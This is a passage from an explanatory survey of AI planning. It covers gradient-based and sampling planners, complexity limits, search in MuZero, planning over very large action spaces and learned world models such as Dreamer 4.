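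Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models*, propose a planner called GRASP to address both problems. An ordinary planner chooses actions and computes the states that follow from them. GRASP adjusts the intermediate states as well, as if it could place the robot anywhere it liked along the way. It then penalises any mismatch between neighbouring states and what the model predicts:

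penalty = Σ ‖F(s_t, a_t) − s_{t+1}‖²

where F is the world model, s_t is the proposed state at step t and a_t is the action. A penalty of zero means that the actions really do lead from each state to the next, at least according to the model. Since each term involves only one step, the computer can evaluate them all at the same time, and no gradient has to pass through the whole sequence.

GRASP also adds random noise to the states, which helps it escape from routes that run straight into a wall. It doesn't use the gradients that show how the model's prediction changes with its input state. In image-based models, a tiny, meaningless change to a state can make the model predict that the goal is one step away, and a planner that followed those gradients would find such changes. Without them, GRASP needs another way to guide the plan towards the goal, so it adds a term that rewards closeness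 to the goal at every predicted state.

Psenka and colleagues tested the planners on Push-T, a task in which a small pusher must move a T-shaped block into a given position. Each planner had 500 trials per horizon and fixed its whole plan in advance.

| Steps | Cross-entropy method | Ordinary gradients | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96.0% | 88.4% | 89.2% |
| 40 | 61.4% | 51.0% | 59.0% |
| 60 | 7.2% | 16.4% | 26.2% |
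| 80 | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10.4% |

A trial counted as a success if the learned model predicted that the plan would reach the goal. This is a poor measure of how a real robot would do, but it is useful for studying search, because a plan that works in the model isn't counted as a failure if it wouldn't work in reality. Most of the decline therefore probably comes from search. The exception would be a distant goal that can be reached in reality but not in the model.

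GRASP has an advantage on long horizons. At 50 steps, its median successful trial took 15 seconds, compared with 96 for the cross-entropy method. But it still fails nine times in ten at 80 steps, and on short tasks the cross-entropy method often does as well or better. GRASP relies on occasional rounds of ordinary gradient descent to turn its loose plan into one that works from start to finish. Without them, its success rate at 40 steps fell from 59% to 1.6%.

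*Semantic World Models* (2025) describes a simpler way to reduce the number of samples. An existing policy proposes an action sequence, so the planner starts near a sensible answer and uses gradients to improve it. The policy has much the same role as AlphaZero's move probabilities.

### The limits that theory sets

Two mathematical results show that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in computation for every problem, though one of them depends on an unproven assumption.

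Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether any plan exists for a STRIPS problem is *PSPACE-complete*. STRIPS is an early planning language that describes states, preconditions and effects using facts that are true or false. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially (for example, as the square or cube) with the size of the problem, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Most computer scientists expect that no algorithm can solve every case of such a problem in polynomial time.

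Bylander's argument that planning needs little memory also suggests why planning can take so long. To find out whether a program can get from one state to another in at most a million actions, it can try every possible halfway state and check each half in the same way. After about 20 halvings, each part is a single action, so the program only has to remember about 20 states at once. But if each state is described by n true-or-false facts, the program may have to try up to 2^n halfway states at every split.

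Plans can also be extremely long. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs, the shortest solution for 20 discs has 1,048,575 moves, and every extra disc roughly doubles that number. A program can describe such a puzzle in a few lines but can't write out the plan quickly.

The second result concerns problems with chance events. Older methods for these compute a value for every state, which is impossible when there are too many. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to avoid this. Their planner tries each of k actions C times in a simulator, does the same from every resulting state, and continues to depth H. It then averages over the chance outcomes and picks the best action at each level, working back to the present. The number of simulator calls is roughly

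(k × C)^H

The number of states doesn't appear in this formula because the planner only needs an average, and the sample size for a good average doesn't depend on how many outcomes are possible. For a similar reason, an opinion poll of a large country needs no more people than a poll of a small one. However, the horizon H is in the exponent. With five actions and ten samples of each, a horizon of 3 takes about 125,000 calls and a horizon of 6 takes nearly 16 billion. The proof's guarantee usually requires far more than ten samples per action.

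Kearns and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions, the number of simulator calls a planner needs must grow exponentially with the horizon. Suppose a planner faces H successive choices between left and right, and only one of the 2^H endpoints has a reward, with nothing along the way to indicate which. If the planner can only query a simulator, it needs on the order of 2^H calls to find the reward, or about a billion for a horizon of 30. With k actions instead of two, the number of endpoints is k^H.

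In this example, a planner would need only one comparison per step, or 30 in all, if it had a value function that identified which half of the tree held the reward. Kearns and colleagues recommend using an estimated value function at the ends of the search tree whenever one is available. The theorem applies to planners without such guidance, but people and trained systems usually have some.

### Why real tasks may be easier

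A worst-case theorem is a poor guide to how hard a particular problem is, as the van puzzle shows. Bylander proved that planning remains PSPACE-complete even if each action requires at most two facts to be true, requires none to be false, and changes at most two. Every action in the van puzzle is that simple. Loading parcel 1 at Ashby, for example, requires the van and the parcel to be there, and changes only whether the parcel is in the van and whether it is at Ashby. The puzzle therefore belongs to this PSPACE-complete class, but A* solves it almost at once.

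An algorithm for a PSPACE-complete class of problems must handle the hardest ones, however rare they are. Bäckström and Jonsson (2011), in *All PSPACE-complete Planning Problems are Equal*, point out that most standard test problems for planners are easier than the general case, and that many planners do well on them. This is partly because the general case includes problems whose shortest plans are exponentially long, and many applications never produce such problems. If the courier firm takes on one more parcel, for example, its plan gets a few actions longer rather than doubling in length.

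The label "PSPACE-complete" is also too coarse to compare planning languages. Bäckström and Jonsson show that planning stays PSPACE-complete even if working out the effect of a single action is as hard as solving a whole STRIPS problem. One task can therefore have the label because it needs a very long plan of easy actions, and another because it needs a few actions whose effects are hard to compute.

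The difficulty also depends on whether a program must find the shortest plan or just any plan. According to Bylander, a slightly modified Blocksworld belongs to a class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, using the same unstacking recipe that Gemini 3.1 Pro often followed. Finding the shortest Blocksworld plan is *NP-hard*, which means that no known algorithm does it in polynomial time for every case. Similar results explain why the relaxed puzzles behind many heuristics are useful. If actions only require facts to be true and only make facts true, a program can quickly decide whether a plan exists, though finding the shortest one can still be hard.

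Real tasks may still be hard. Planning can be NP-hard even when every plan is short, and a firm delivering hundreds of parcels may be unable to find the best route. Bylander set aside methods that solve most but not all cases, though he accepted that they are legitimate when partial or approximate solutions are enough. The difficulty of a typical task depends on the length of its plans and the quality of the available guidance, and researchers have to measure both.

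### Search in training and search at decision time

AlphaZero uses search in both training and play. During training, the moves that the search selects become targets for the network, which learns to suggest them without searching. In real games, the program searches again, starting from the network's improved suggestions. How well the trained program plays doesn't show which use of search matters more.

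Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, examined the role of search in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model instead of being given the rules. They trained versions that used search in different ways on eight tasks, including two Atari video games, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, simulated robot control and Go on a small board. They scored performance on a scale where 0% is an untrained policy and 100% is the full system.

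| Use of search | Median score |
|---|---|
| One step of lookahead for training targets only | 46.7% |
| Deep search for training targets | 68.5% |
| Deep search to choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and deep search in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit came during training, when search gave the network better examples to copy and led it into more useful situations. Search during the final test added about ten points, and it made a large difference only in Go and in Acrobot, a task that involves swinging a two-jointed pendulum upright. Even in Go and Sokoban, training with searches only two steps deep produced a reasonably good policy.

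More search also had little effect on the finished system in most tasks. With 625 simulations per action, well above the usual number, the median score was 4.7 points below the baseline. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that errors in the learned model may have built up. They then gave the planner the real simulator, which raised scores by a median of only about two points, although the score in one game, Ms. Pacman, more than doubled. That gain may overstate the benefit of an accurate model, since the simulator also revealed information hidden from the player, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

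One test kept the exact simulator but replaced tree search with *breadth-first search*, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. Performance fell sharply, and in Sokoban the planner did much worse than the same system's policy did without search. The value function was probably the cause, because it had learned mostly from moves the policy would make and was unreliable for others. Tree search avoided those other moves because it followed the policy, whereas breadth-first search tried them all and chose whichever the value function overrated most. A perfect model was therefore not enough, because the search also relied on a value function that was accurate only in familiar situations.

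Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) had found a similar difference between games when they introduced MuZero in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. In Go, MuZero kept improving with up to ten seconds of thinking per move, although it had trained with about a tenth of a second. Across the Atari games, the benefit of more search levelled off at around 100 simulations, and MuZero played well even with one. Precise lookahead matters more in Go, where one reply can refute a plan that otherwise looks sound.

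These experiments are now old, and they tested one design on tasks with few hidden facts. Since then, developers have built systems that use much more computation when making a decision, especially reasoning models. The large performance gap between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on formal puzzles doesn't isolate the effect of this extra computation, because the two models also differ in their training.

### Language models as parts of a search

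A language model can also be one part of a conventional search. In some systems, an ordinary program keeps the list of states, while the model generates the states that can follow from each one and checks whether the goal has been met. This makes search possible for tasks described only in plain English.

Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Planning in the LLM Era* that such systems give up two guarantees of classical planners. A planner is *sound* if every plan it returns is valid, and *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists. A language model makes the search unsound if it wrongly lists a direct drive from Ashby to Corley as one of the van's options, and incomplete if it leaves out the route through Dunmore.

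The search also loses completeness because the models are slow. At one second per call, searching a million states would take more than eleven days, while a conventional program might need seconds. Developers therefore limit how deep or wide the search can go. If the van's planner kept only two of the five options at each step, it might discard the one required for the solution. According to Katz and colleagues, these restricted searches often need far more calls to the model without reliably producing better results.

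Their alternative is to have the language model write code before the search begins: one function that lists the possible next states, another that tests for the goal, and perhaps a heuristic. People or programs can test the code, and an ordinary search algorithm can then run it millions of times without calling the model again. The search algorithm's guarantees hold again if the first two functions are correct. The heuristic is a relatively safe place for a component that is sometimes wrong, because an error there can waste time or lead to a longer plan, but a complete search will still find a valid one.

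*Planning in the LLM Era* is a position paper that argues for a research programme. Its early examples of models that could write only the simplest plans no longer describe the best models, as of 2026. Its arguments about computation and guarantees still apply, because even a very good model can return an invalid plan and has to start from scratch on every new problem.

Writing the code is also harder outside formal puzzles. Katz and colleagues give the example of AppWorld, a test in which an agent operates everyday apps through their programming interfaces. If a user asks it to send a payment to all their friends, the planner has no count of the friends at the start. It may also be unable to determine whether a particular payment is allowed until the app responds, so no function written in advance can list the next states correctly.

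## What very large action spaces do to planning

A tree search usually starts by listing the legal actions, and the van never has more than five to list. No program can list every sentence an assistant might write or every way a robot might move its arm. In such cases the planner has to work from a small selection of actions, and even with a perfect model it can't find a plan that needs an action outside that selection.

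### Four kinds of large action space

The simplest kind of large action space is a long list of actions. White has 20 legal first moves in chess, and Go has 362 possible actions, counting the pass. Recommender systems at companies such as YouTube and Amazon choose among hundreds of millions of items, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces* (Dulac-Arnold, Evans and colleagues, 2015).

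Other actions are combinations of parts that the system chooses together. The number of combinations is the product of the number of options for each part:

|A| = m₁ × m₂ × … × m_N

*Improving and Accelerating Offline RL in Large Discrete Action Spaces* (Landers, Killian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated dog with 38 controls and up to 30 settings for each, which makes up to 30^38, or about 1.35 × 10^56, possible actions. In the strategy game StarCraft II, a player commands many units, and DeepMind's program AlphaStar has about 10^26 choices per step by the usual estimate.

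Practical work often requires choosing combinations too. In *Latent Spherical Flow Policy for Reinforcement Learning with Combinatorial Actions*, Kong, Satish and colleagues (2026) study how a health worker should choose a group of people to test for sexually transmitted infections. With ten tests and 100 eligible people, there are about 17 trillion possible groups. Such problems often have strict rules, and in this one each person tested must be a contact of someone already tested.

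Continuous controls, such as the force of a motor, have infinitely many values, but neighbouring values usually have similar effects, so a designer can divide the range into steps. The dog's 30 settings are steps of this kind.

Some actions are open-ended, such as writing a sentence, a computer program or a step in a proof. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments can write about 10^94 different sequences of 20 fragments. Nearly all of them are nonsense. A planner also can't assume that similarly worded sequences have similar effects, since adding "not" can reverse an instruction.

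### Good actions that the planner never tries

Suppose one action in 1,000 is good, and a planner draws 300 actions at random. The probability that at least one of them is good is

1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 0.26

or about 26%. With 3,000 draws it would be 95%, so for a single decision the planner can make up for poor guesses with more computing time.

Suppose a plan consists of five such choices, all five must be right, and the planner can't tell whether a plan works until the end. A random plan succeeds with probability (1/1,000)^5, or 10^−15. The chance that 300 random plans include a successful one is about 3 in 10^13, and trying 3,000 would only raise it to about 3 in 10^12.

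The planner would do much better if it could check each choice before moving on to the next. With 300 draws for each, it would get all five right about once in 850 attempts. Better proposals help even more:

| Share of proposals that are good | 300 draws, one choice | 300 draws, five choices that must all be right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 3 in 10^13 |
| 1 in 20 | over 99.9% | about 1 in 11,000 |
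| 1 in 3 | over 99.9% | 71% |

This calculation depends on the share of actions that are good, not on the total number of actions. Sampling a good action is no harder when 1,000 out of a million are good than when one out of 1,000 is. Large spaces cause trouble when good actions make up a smaller share, as happens when several parts of an action must all be right. Poor sampling was also the main reason the robot planner still failed on some tasks with oracle dynamics.

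### More actions to learn about

A planner that relies on a learned policy or value function also needs experience of the actions it compares. Zhou and Mannor (2025), in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space*, give the example of a pharmacist who doesn't know which drug will suit a patient. The *regret* is the total benefit lost by trying other drugs instead of always giving the best one. For a standard learning method, the expected regret after N attempts with |A| drugs is at most

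C × √(|A| × N × log N)

where C is a constant. With 100 times as many drugs, this limit is ten times as high. The formula is a guarantee about how bad things can get, and it assumes that a trial of one drug reveals nothing about the others. In practice, drugs with similar compositions tend to have similar effects, so a learner that knows the compositions can get by with far fewer trials.

Large action spaces can also make training unstable. Many systems learn with *policy gradients*, which raise or lower the probability of an action according to how well it turned out. *Breaking the Grid* (Hoppe, Akkerman and colleagues, 2026) explains that as the number of actions grows, the probability of each one shrinks and the random variation in these updates grows proportionally. The system then needs more experience to tell a real improvement from luck.

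### Picking the most overrated action

Even a planner that can rate every action makes errors in its ratings. When it picks the action with the highest rating, it tends to pick one it has greatly overrated, and this gets worse as the number of actions grows.

Suppose one action is worth 2 and all the others are worth 0. The planner's estimates of these values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The middle column below shows the average highest estimate if every action were worth 0, and the last column shows how often the planner picks the action worth 2.

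| Number of actions | Average highest estimate when all are worth 0 | Chance of picking the good action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0.3% |

With a million actions, the planner almost always picks a worthless one and estimates its value at more than twice that of the good one. These figures are only illustrative because they assume independent errors, which are rare in practice. The effect is weaker if similar actions have similar errors. Even so, drawing more samples may stop helping, or even do harm, unless the estimates also improve.

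The problem is particularly serious in *offline reinforcement learning*, where a system learns from a fixed set of recordings. Landers and colleagues explain that the value function must estimate the values of actions that never occur in the recordings. If it overestimates one, training takes that value as the maximum and passes it back to earlier states. An offline system can't discover the mistake by trying the action, as a system that learns by acting can.

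Hoppe and colleagues reduce the effect during training by using an average of several candidate actions as the target, with more weight on those with higher ratings, instead of the single highest-rated action. One wild estimate then usually has less influence. Averaging only makes sense for actions with numerical parts, such as order quantities, so the method doesn't work when the actions are sentences.

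### Why a simple value function may not be enough

An accurate value function can let a planner avoid exponential search. A planner without one may still have a description of the function's form.

Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, asked whether this knowledge is enough. In their setting, the optimal value of each state is a weighted sum of d features:

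v*(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θ_dφ_d(s)

For the courier firm, the features φ might include the number of undelivered parcels and the distance to the depot. The planner has access to the features of a state but not to the weights θ. It can call a simulator, and the question is how many calls it needs to act almost optimally over a horizon of H steps.

The answer depends on the number of actions, A. If A is small and fixed, a planner called TensorPlan, which first appeared in *On Query-efficient Planning in MDPs under Linear Realizability* (2021), needs a number of calls that grows polynomially with

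(d × H / δ)^A

where δ is the loss that the user will accept. A is in the exponent because the planner doesn't know which action is best. The value of a state should equal the reward for the best action plus the value of the state it leads to. The planner can therefore reject a set of weights only if this equation fails for every action at once. Testing all the actions together involves products of up to A weights, and the number of such products grows roughly as d^A. If d × H / δ is 1,000, the expression above equals a million for two actions and 10^30 for ten. In practice, then, even the favourable half of the theorem helps only when there are very few actions.

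The other half concerns larger action sets. Once A reaches the smaller of d^(1/4) and H^(1/2), the worst-case number of calls any planner needs grows exponentially with that quantity. For 10,000 features and a horizon of 100 steps, both equal 10. The earlier *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020) showed that planning is this hard, but only with an exponentially large action set.

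The theorem describes how the number of simulator calls grows in sufficiently large problems, so it doesn't show that a particular task with ten actions is infeasible. The growth is also slow at first, because doubling the exponent takes 16 times as many features and four times the horizon. One exception is when nothing in the environment is random and the features describe the values of actions as well as states. The number of simulator calls a planner needs then doesn't depend on the number of actions.

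Splitting each decision into smaller ones can avoid the problem if the task has suitable structure. A choice among 1,024 actions, for example, could become ten yes-or-no choices. The planner would then need features that describe the value of a partly chosen action, and Weisz and colleagues point out that their theorem rules out any general way to derive a small set of such features from the original ones.

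### Looking up the nearest real action

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues designed a system called Wolpertinger for choosing among large numbers of actions. It represents each action as a point in a continuous space, ideally with similar actions close together. A neural network takes the current state and outputs a point, which usually doesn't match any real action. The program then finds the k real actions nearest to that point and picks the one that a value function rates highest. With an approximate search method, lookup time grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions.

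In one test, the system learned to swing up and balance a pole on a moving cart, using a million possible levels of force. It did well with k = 1, which means that it took the nearest action. In another test, it had to cross a grid while avoiding puddles, and each action was one of 1,048,576 complete plans of 20 moves to the right or down. The system found a near-optimal policy, and training ran up to 1,250 times faster than when it used the value function to rate every plan.

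The third test was a simulated recommender system with 13,138 items, based on data from a real one. The system failed to learn with only one candidate item (k = 1), but with 5% or 10% of the items as candidates it did about as well as with all of them. The pole task had 76 times as many actions, but it was easier because two similar forces have nearly the same effect. In the recommender task, some items were good in many states and others only in particular ones, so an item's position was a poor guide to its value.

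Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also calculated how much a planner gains from checking more neighbours, the actions closest to its initial proposal. Suppose one neighbour in five is broken and worth 5 less than the proposal, while the rest are spread evenly in value from 1 below it to 1 above. The best of k neighbours then falls short of the highest possible value by an average of 2.0 for k = 1, 0.23 for k = 10 and 0.025 for k = 100. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few neighbours, provided the value function can recognise the broken ones.

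Wolpertinger needs people to supply a sensible position for every action. It also has to discover good actions. On the larger recommender tasks, it typically performed about half as well with random exploration as it did when the simulator provided promising items to try. The method also has to store the full list of actions, and it ran out of memory when Hoppe and colleagues tested it with 10^10 actions.

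### Sampling actions in a tree search

In *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) adapted MuZero's tree search to action spaces that can't be listed in full. Each time the search reaches a new state, their program, Sampled MuZero, draws K actions from the policy and searches only those.

The PUCT rule also needs a correction. Its bonus favours actions to which the policy gives a high probability, but the program is already more likely to draw those actions, so the policy's preference would count twice. Sampled MuZero therefore divides the bonus by the probability of drawing the action. If it samples directly from the policy, the drawn actions start with roughly equal bonuses, and the search has to determine which is best.

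In Go, the program came close to the strength of ordinary MuZero with 50 samples from the 362 possible actions. In the video game Ms. Pacman, which has 18 actions, two samples were too few, but three gave results close to those from the full set. Hubert and colleagues ran each of these configurations only once, so small differences between them are unreliable. They also trained the program to move a simulated human body with 56 controls. With just three settings per control, the body would have about 5 × 10^26 possible actions, but the program beat earlier published results on all the tasks with less than a tenth as much practice.

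Like AlphaZero, the program can miss a good move if its policy gives that move a low probability. At a probability of 0.001, 50 draws include the move only about 5% of the time. The program therefore adds random noise to the probabilities at the start of each search, so that it occasionally tries moves it would otherwise neglect. Even so, early in training, when the policy is still poor, the samples may include too few good moves.

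Good sampling also can't make up for other real-world difficulties, such as delays and missing information. On tasks that imitated these difficulties, Sampled MuZero scored 289 when controlling a simulated human body at the easiest level, against 103 for the best alternative. At the hardest level it scored 1.2, and no alternative scored above 1.4.

### Choosing one part at a time

If an action has several parts, a system can choose each part separately. For the simulated dog, that means rating 38 × 30 = 1,140 options instead of 10^56 combinations. But parts that are good separately may not fit together. Suppose two vans need to cover two towns, Brook and Corley, and either van can go to either town. If a separate coin toss decides where each van goes, both go to the same town half the time.

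The system can avoid this by choosing for one van at a time, taking the first van's destination into account when it chooses for the second. But somebody has to fix the order in advance, and the system has to make the first choice before it has settled the others.

Landers and colleagues propose a third approach, called SPIN. It first learns which parts tend to go together by hiding some parts of recorded actions and predicting them from the rest. It then keeps this knowledge fixed while it learns which actions bring rewards. They compared it with separate choice, choice in sequence, and SAINT, a system with a similar network that learns both things at once. The table shows average scores on four simulated movement tasks, for two of the four types of recordings in the study:

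| Method | Mix of random, medium and expert recordings | Expert recordings only |
|---|---|---|
| Separate choice | 388 | 778 |
| Choice in sequence | 396 | 770 |
| SAINT | 439 | 773 |
| SPIN | 499 | 779 |

With expert recordings, choosing each part of an action separately worked as well as any other method. This may be because the experts behaved consistently, so the most common setting for each part already belonged to a good combination. With recordings of mixed quality, a system that chooses the parts separately can combine one half of a good action with the other half of a bad one.

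SPIN only partly solves the problem of the two vans. It sets the probabilities using what it has learned about how parts fit together, but it still draws each part separately. It can learn to send the first van to Brook and the second to Corley every time, but if it tries to alternate randomly between the two valid arrangements, it will sometimes send both vans to the same town.

For problems with strict rules, Kong and colleagues put the parts of an action together with a *solver*, a conventional program that finds the allowed combination with the lowest total weight. In a routing problem, for example, their neural network assigns a weight to each road, and the solver returns the valid route with the lowest total. The network learns to set weights that lead to good long-term results.

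Across four tasks involving scheduling, routing, assignment and intervention, this system scored an average of 27.6. A simpler method that drew 100 valid actions and picked the one with the highest estimated value scored 18.2. This suggests that 100 samples are a weak substitute for a solver that can use the rules directly, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling because the two systems also differ in how they learn. The solver has to run for every real decision, and somebody has to write down the rules.

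### Searching around a proposal in spaces of 10^36 actions

Hoppe and colleagues propose Distance-Guided Reinforcement Learning, which combines ideas from Wolpertinger and separate choice. A neural network proposes a value for every part of the action. For each part, the program then draws a nearby permitted value, with closer values more likely. It repeats these draws perhaps 40 times to get 40 complete candidates, then uses a value function to pick one. Unlike Wolpertinger, the system doesn't have to store a list of all the actions.

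An earlier method searched around the proposal mainly by changing one part at a time. With 20 parts and up to two steps in either direction, this reaches at most 81 actions. Sampling all the parts together can reach any of 5^20, or about 95 trillion, actions. This helps when two changes are useful only in combination, such as leasing a second van and hiring a second driver.

The system worked in spaces of up to 10^36 actions, and it beat the best competing method by up to 66% in a maze task where neighbouring options had unrelated effects. Each decision took about 3 milliseconds even as the action space grew, but training needed two to four times as many practice runs in the largest mazes and recommender tasks as in the small ones.

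Forty candidates can't cover a neighbourhood of 95 trillion actions, let alone a space of 10^36. Hoppe and colleagues acknowledge that the local search only refines the choice, and that the method depends on training to move the proposal towards better regions. The method works well when small changes to an action cause small changes in its value, as with order quantities for a warehouse. If neighbouring options have unrelated effects, the mathematical guarantee of improvement no longer applies, although the system still did well in tests of this kind. A trained system also fails if somebody reorders the options, because the positions it learned no longer refer to the same actions.

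### A fixed shortlist

Another remedy is to reduce the action space once, before any particular decision. A pharmacy, for example, stocks a limited range of drugs that covers most needs, and the pharmacist chooses from that range instead of considering every drug in the world for each patient.

Zhou and Mannor analyse a method that builds such a range from examples. It samples typical environments, which here are patients, finds a near-optimal action for each one and keeps those actions. If a group of similar drugs contains the best treatment for 5% of patients, the chance that 60 random patients include none of those patients is 0.95^60, or about 5%. The method is therefore unlikely to miss a common need, and it doesn't have to cover every possible drug. An even grid would be far larger, with 10^10 drugs if each drug had ten properties with ten levels each.

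A shortlist reduces the loss incurred while learning but adds a loss whenever the best action isn't on it. Zhou and Mannor prove limits on the average loss, which can be small even if the shortlist is useless for a patient with a rare disease. The method also needs a set of related environments, and someone must first find a good action for each, using the full action space. It therefore makes sense for a pharmacy that will see thousands of similar patients, but not for a firm that faces an unusual decision once.

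### Language models as proposers

When actions are open-ended, a language model can propose which ones to search. In Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, a language model suggests steps of a mathematical proof in Lean, a formal language in which a program can check whether each step is valid. A search similar to AlphaZero's then explores the suggested steps. The model assigns almost no probability to most possible strings of symbols, so the search never has to consider them.

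Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The score was equivalent to a silver medal, but Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) notes that it took several days of computation. AlphaProof had also trained on millions of problems that it formulated itself. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account.

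The size of an action space matters less than whether a planner has some structure or prior knowledge that narrows the choice. A proof has vastly more possible steps than the 13,138 items in the recommender task where Wolpertinger failed with k = 1, so the number of actions alone can't explain which tasks are feasible. AlphaProof had a model that proposed plausible steps and a checker that rejected every invalid proof. In the recommender task, the single nearest item was often a poor choice, and Wolpertinger had no other way to narrow the list until it could compare several neighbours.

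The owner of the courier firm could also ask a language model for options nobody had listed, such as paying a neighbour to carry parcels to Corley. This gets around the limits of a fixed action space, but no program can check business ideas as Lean checks proofs. If the model produces 300 proposals and another model rates them, the top-rated one may just be the most overrated. The proposals may also be variations on a few familiar ideas, so that 300 offer little more choice than five. Another approach is to group small actions into reusable skills, which can shrink the space by reducing the number of decisions that all have to be right.

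## Learned world models and the errors they pass to the planner

Most of the search methods above used an exact model. Nobody can write exact rules for a cluttered kitchen or for a courier firm's customers, so planning there requires a world model learned from recordings. Such a model is always slightly wrong, and the planner has no other information about what its plans will do.

### Encode, predict, repeat

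A typical world model has an *encoder*, which turns an observation such as a camera image into a list of numbers called a *latent state*. It also has a *predictor*, which takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state. If E is the encoder, F the predictor and o₀ the current observation, a rollout looks like this:

z₀ = E(o₀), z₁ = F(z₀, a₀), z₂ = F(z₁, a₁), and so on

The model learns from recordings of observations and actions. A training program runs it on one moment of a recording, compares its prediction with what happened next, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

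During planning, future observations don't exist yet, so the model uses each prediction as the input for the next step. In a 20-step rollout, only the first prediction starts from a real observation, while the other 19 start from earlier predictions and carry over their errors. A model trained only on real states may also do badly on slightly inaccurate ones, because its training data contained nothing like them.

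### What the model predicts

*World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, classifies models partly by what they predict. Some must be able to reproduce the next observation, usually a video frame. People can watch the predicted video and spot mistakes, and the same model can serve many tasks. But the model also has to reproduce shadows, textures and other details that don't affect any decision.

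*V-JEPA 2* avoids this by predicting only a numerical summary of the next image, as produced by an encoder trained on internet video. The summary can leave out details that are irrelevant or impossible to predict. However, the planner can't account for anything the summary omits, and since the prediction isn't a picture, nobody can spot the omission by looking at it.

Researchers disagree about whether world models should reconstruct pixels. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that doing so wastes a model's capacity. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* accepts that reproducing exact pixels shouldn't be the ultimate goal but recommends reconstruction to find out what information a model has lost.

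MuZero predicts even less, only rewards, values and policies. Schrittwieser and colleagues describe three functions. The first turns the board or screen into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and an action and returns the next hidden state and the immediate reward. The third computes a policy and a value from each hidden state. Training runs the model five steps along a recorded game and penalises only errors in reward, value and policy, so the hidden state doesn't have to resemble the board or contain enough information to reconstruct it.

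In Go, MuZero played slightly better than AlphaZero, which was given the exact rules, while using less computation per position in its search. So a learned model can be good enough for very deep planning. But MuZero played its practice games under the real rules, so it could collect as much accurate experience as it needed, which a robot or a courier firm can't do.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, explain why a model can leave out so much. Many planning methods repeat one calculation, which estimates the value of a state from the state that follows it:

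T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ × v(S′)]

Here the policy π chooses the action A, r is the immediate reward, S′ is the next state and v gives each state a value. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E[…] is the average over chance outcomes. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if this calculation gives the same result in both models for every state and for every policy and value function in those sets.

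Suppose the drive from Brook to Corley takes either 50 or 70 minutes, with equal probability, and a simple model always predicts 60. If each minute costs the firm $1, the average cost is $60 both in reality and in the model, so the simple model is as good for planning as an accurate one. If the customer also charges a $100 penalty for any drive over 65 minutes, the real average cost rises to $110, but the model still predicts $60. Whether the simple model is equivalent to the accurate one therefore depends on the cost function.

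Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or value functions can only shrink the set of equivalent models, and that with enough of them only the true model remains. For a problem with 500 states and five actions, five suitable policies and 500 independent value functions are at most what this requires. If a planner uses only a few of each, many more models remain equivalent.

They also prove that the model that best fits the recorded transitions may not be value equivalent, even when another model of the same type is. When capacity is limited, the best general predictor can therefore be the wrong model for a particular planner. However, a specialised model depends on the reward. If the courier's contract gains a penalty clause, a MuZero-style model needs retraining, whereas a full model of travel times can be reused with a new planning objective.

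### Practising Minecraft in imagination

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind system that used a detailed video model to learn Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and making things from them. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond. An earlier Dreamer, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), found diamonds by playing the game itself for up to 100 million steps, whereas Dreamer 4 learned only from 2,541 hours of recorded human play.

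The system first learned to predict the video, then to copy the players' actions and predict rewards. Finally, it improved its policy by practising inside the world model. Hafner and colleagues tested it in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new world. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. A policy that started from Google's Gemma 3 model and only copied human players made an iron pickaxe in 11%.

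A person also tried 16 tasks inside the world model, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14. In the best earlier model, which tended to add large structures that the player had never built, the person completed only five. But Dreamer 4's model receives only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

A world model of this kind also needs relatively little labelled data. When only 100 of the 2,541 hours included a record of the players' actions, the model achieved 85% of the possible gain on one measure of image accuracy and all of it on another. This matters for robotics because ordinary video is plentiful but recordings of a robot's actions are scarce.

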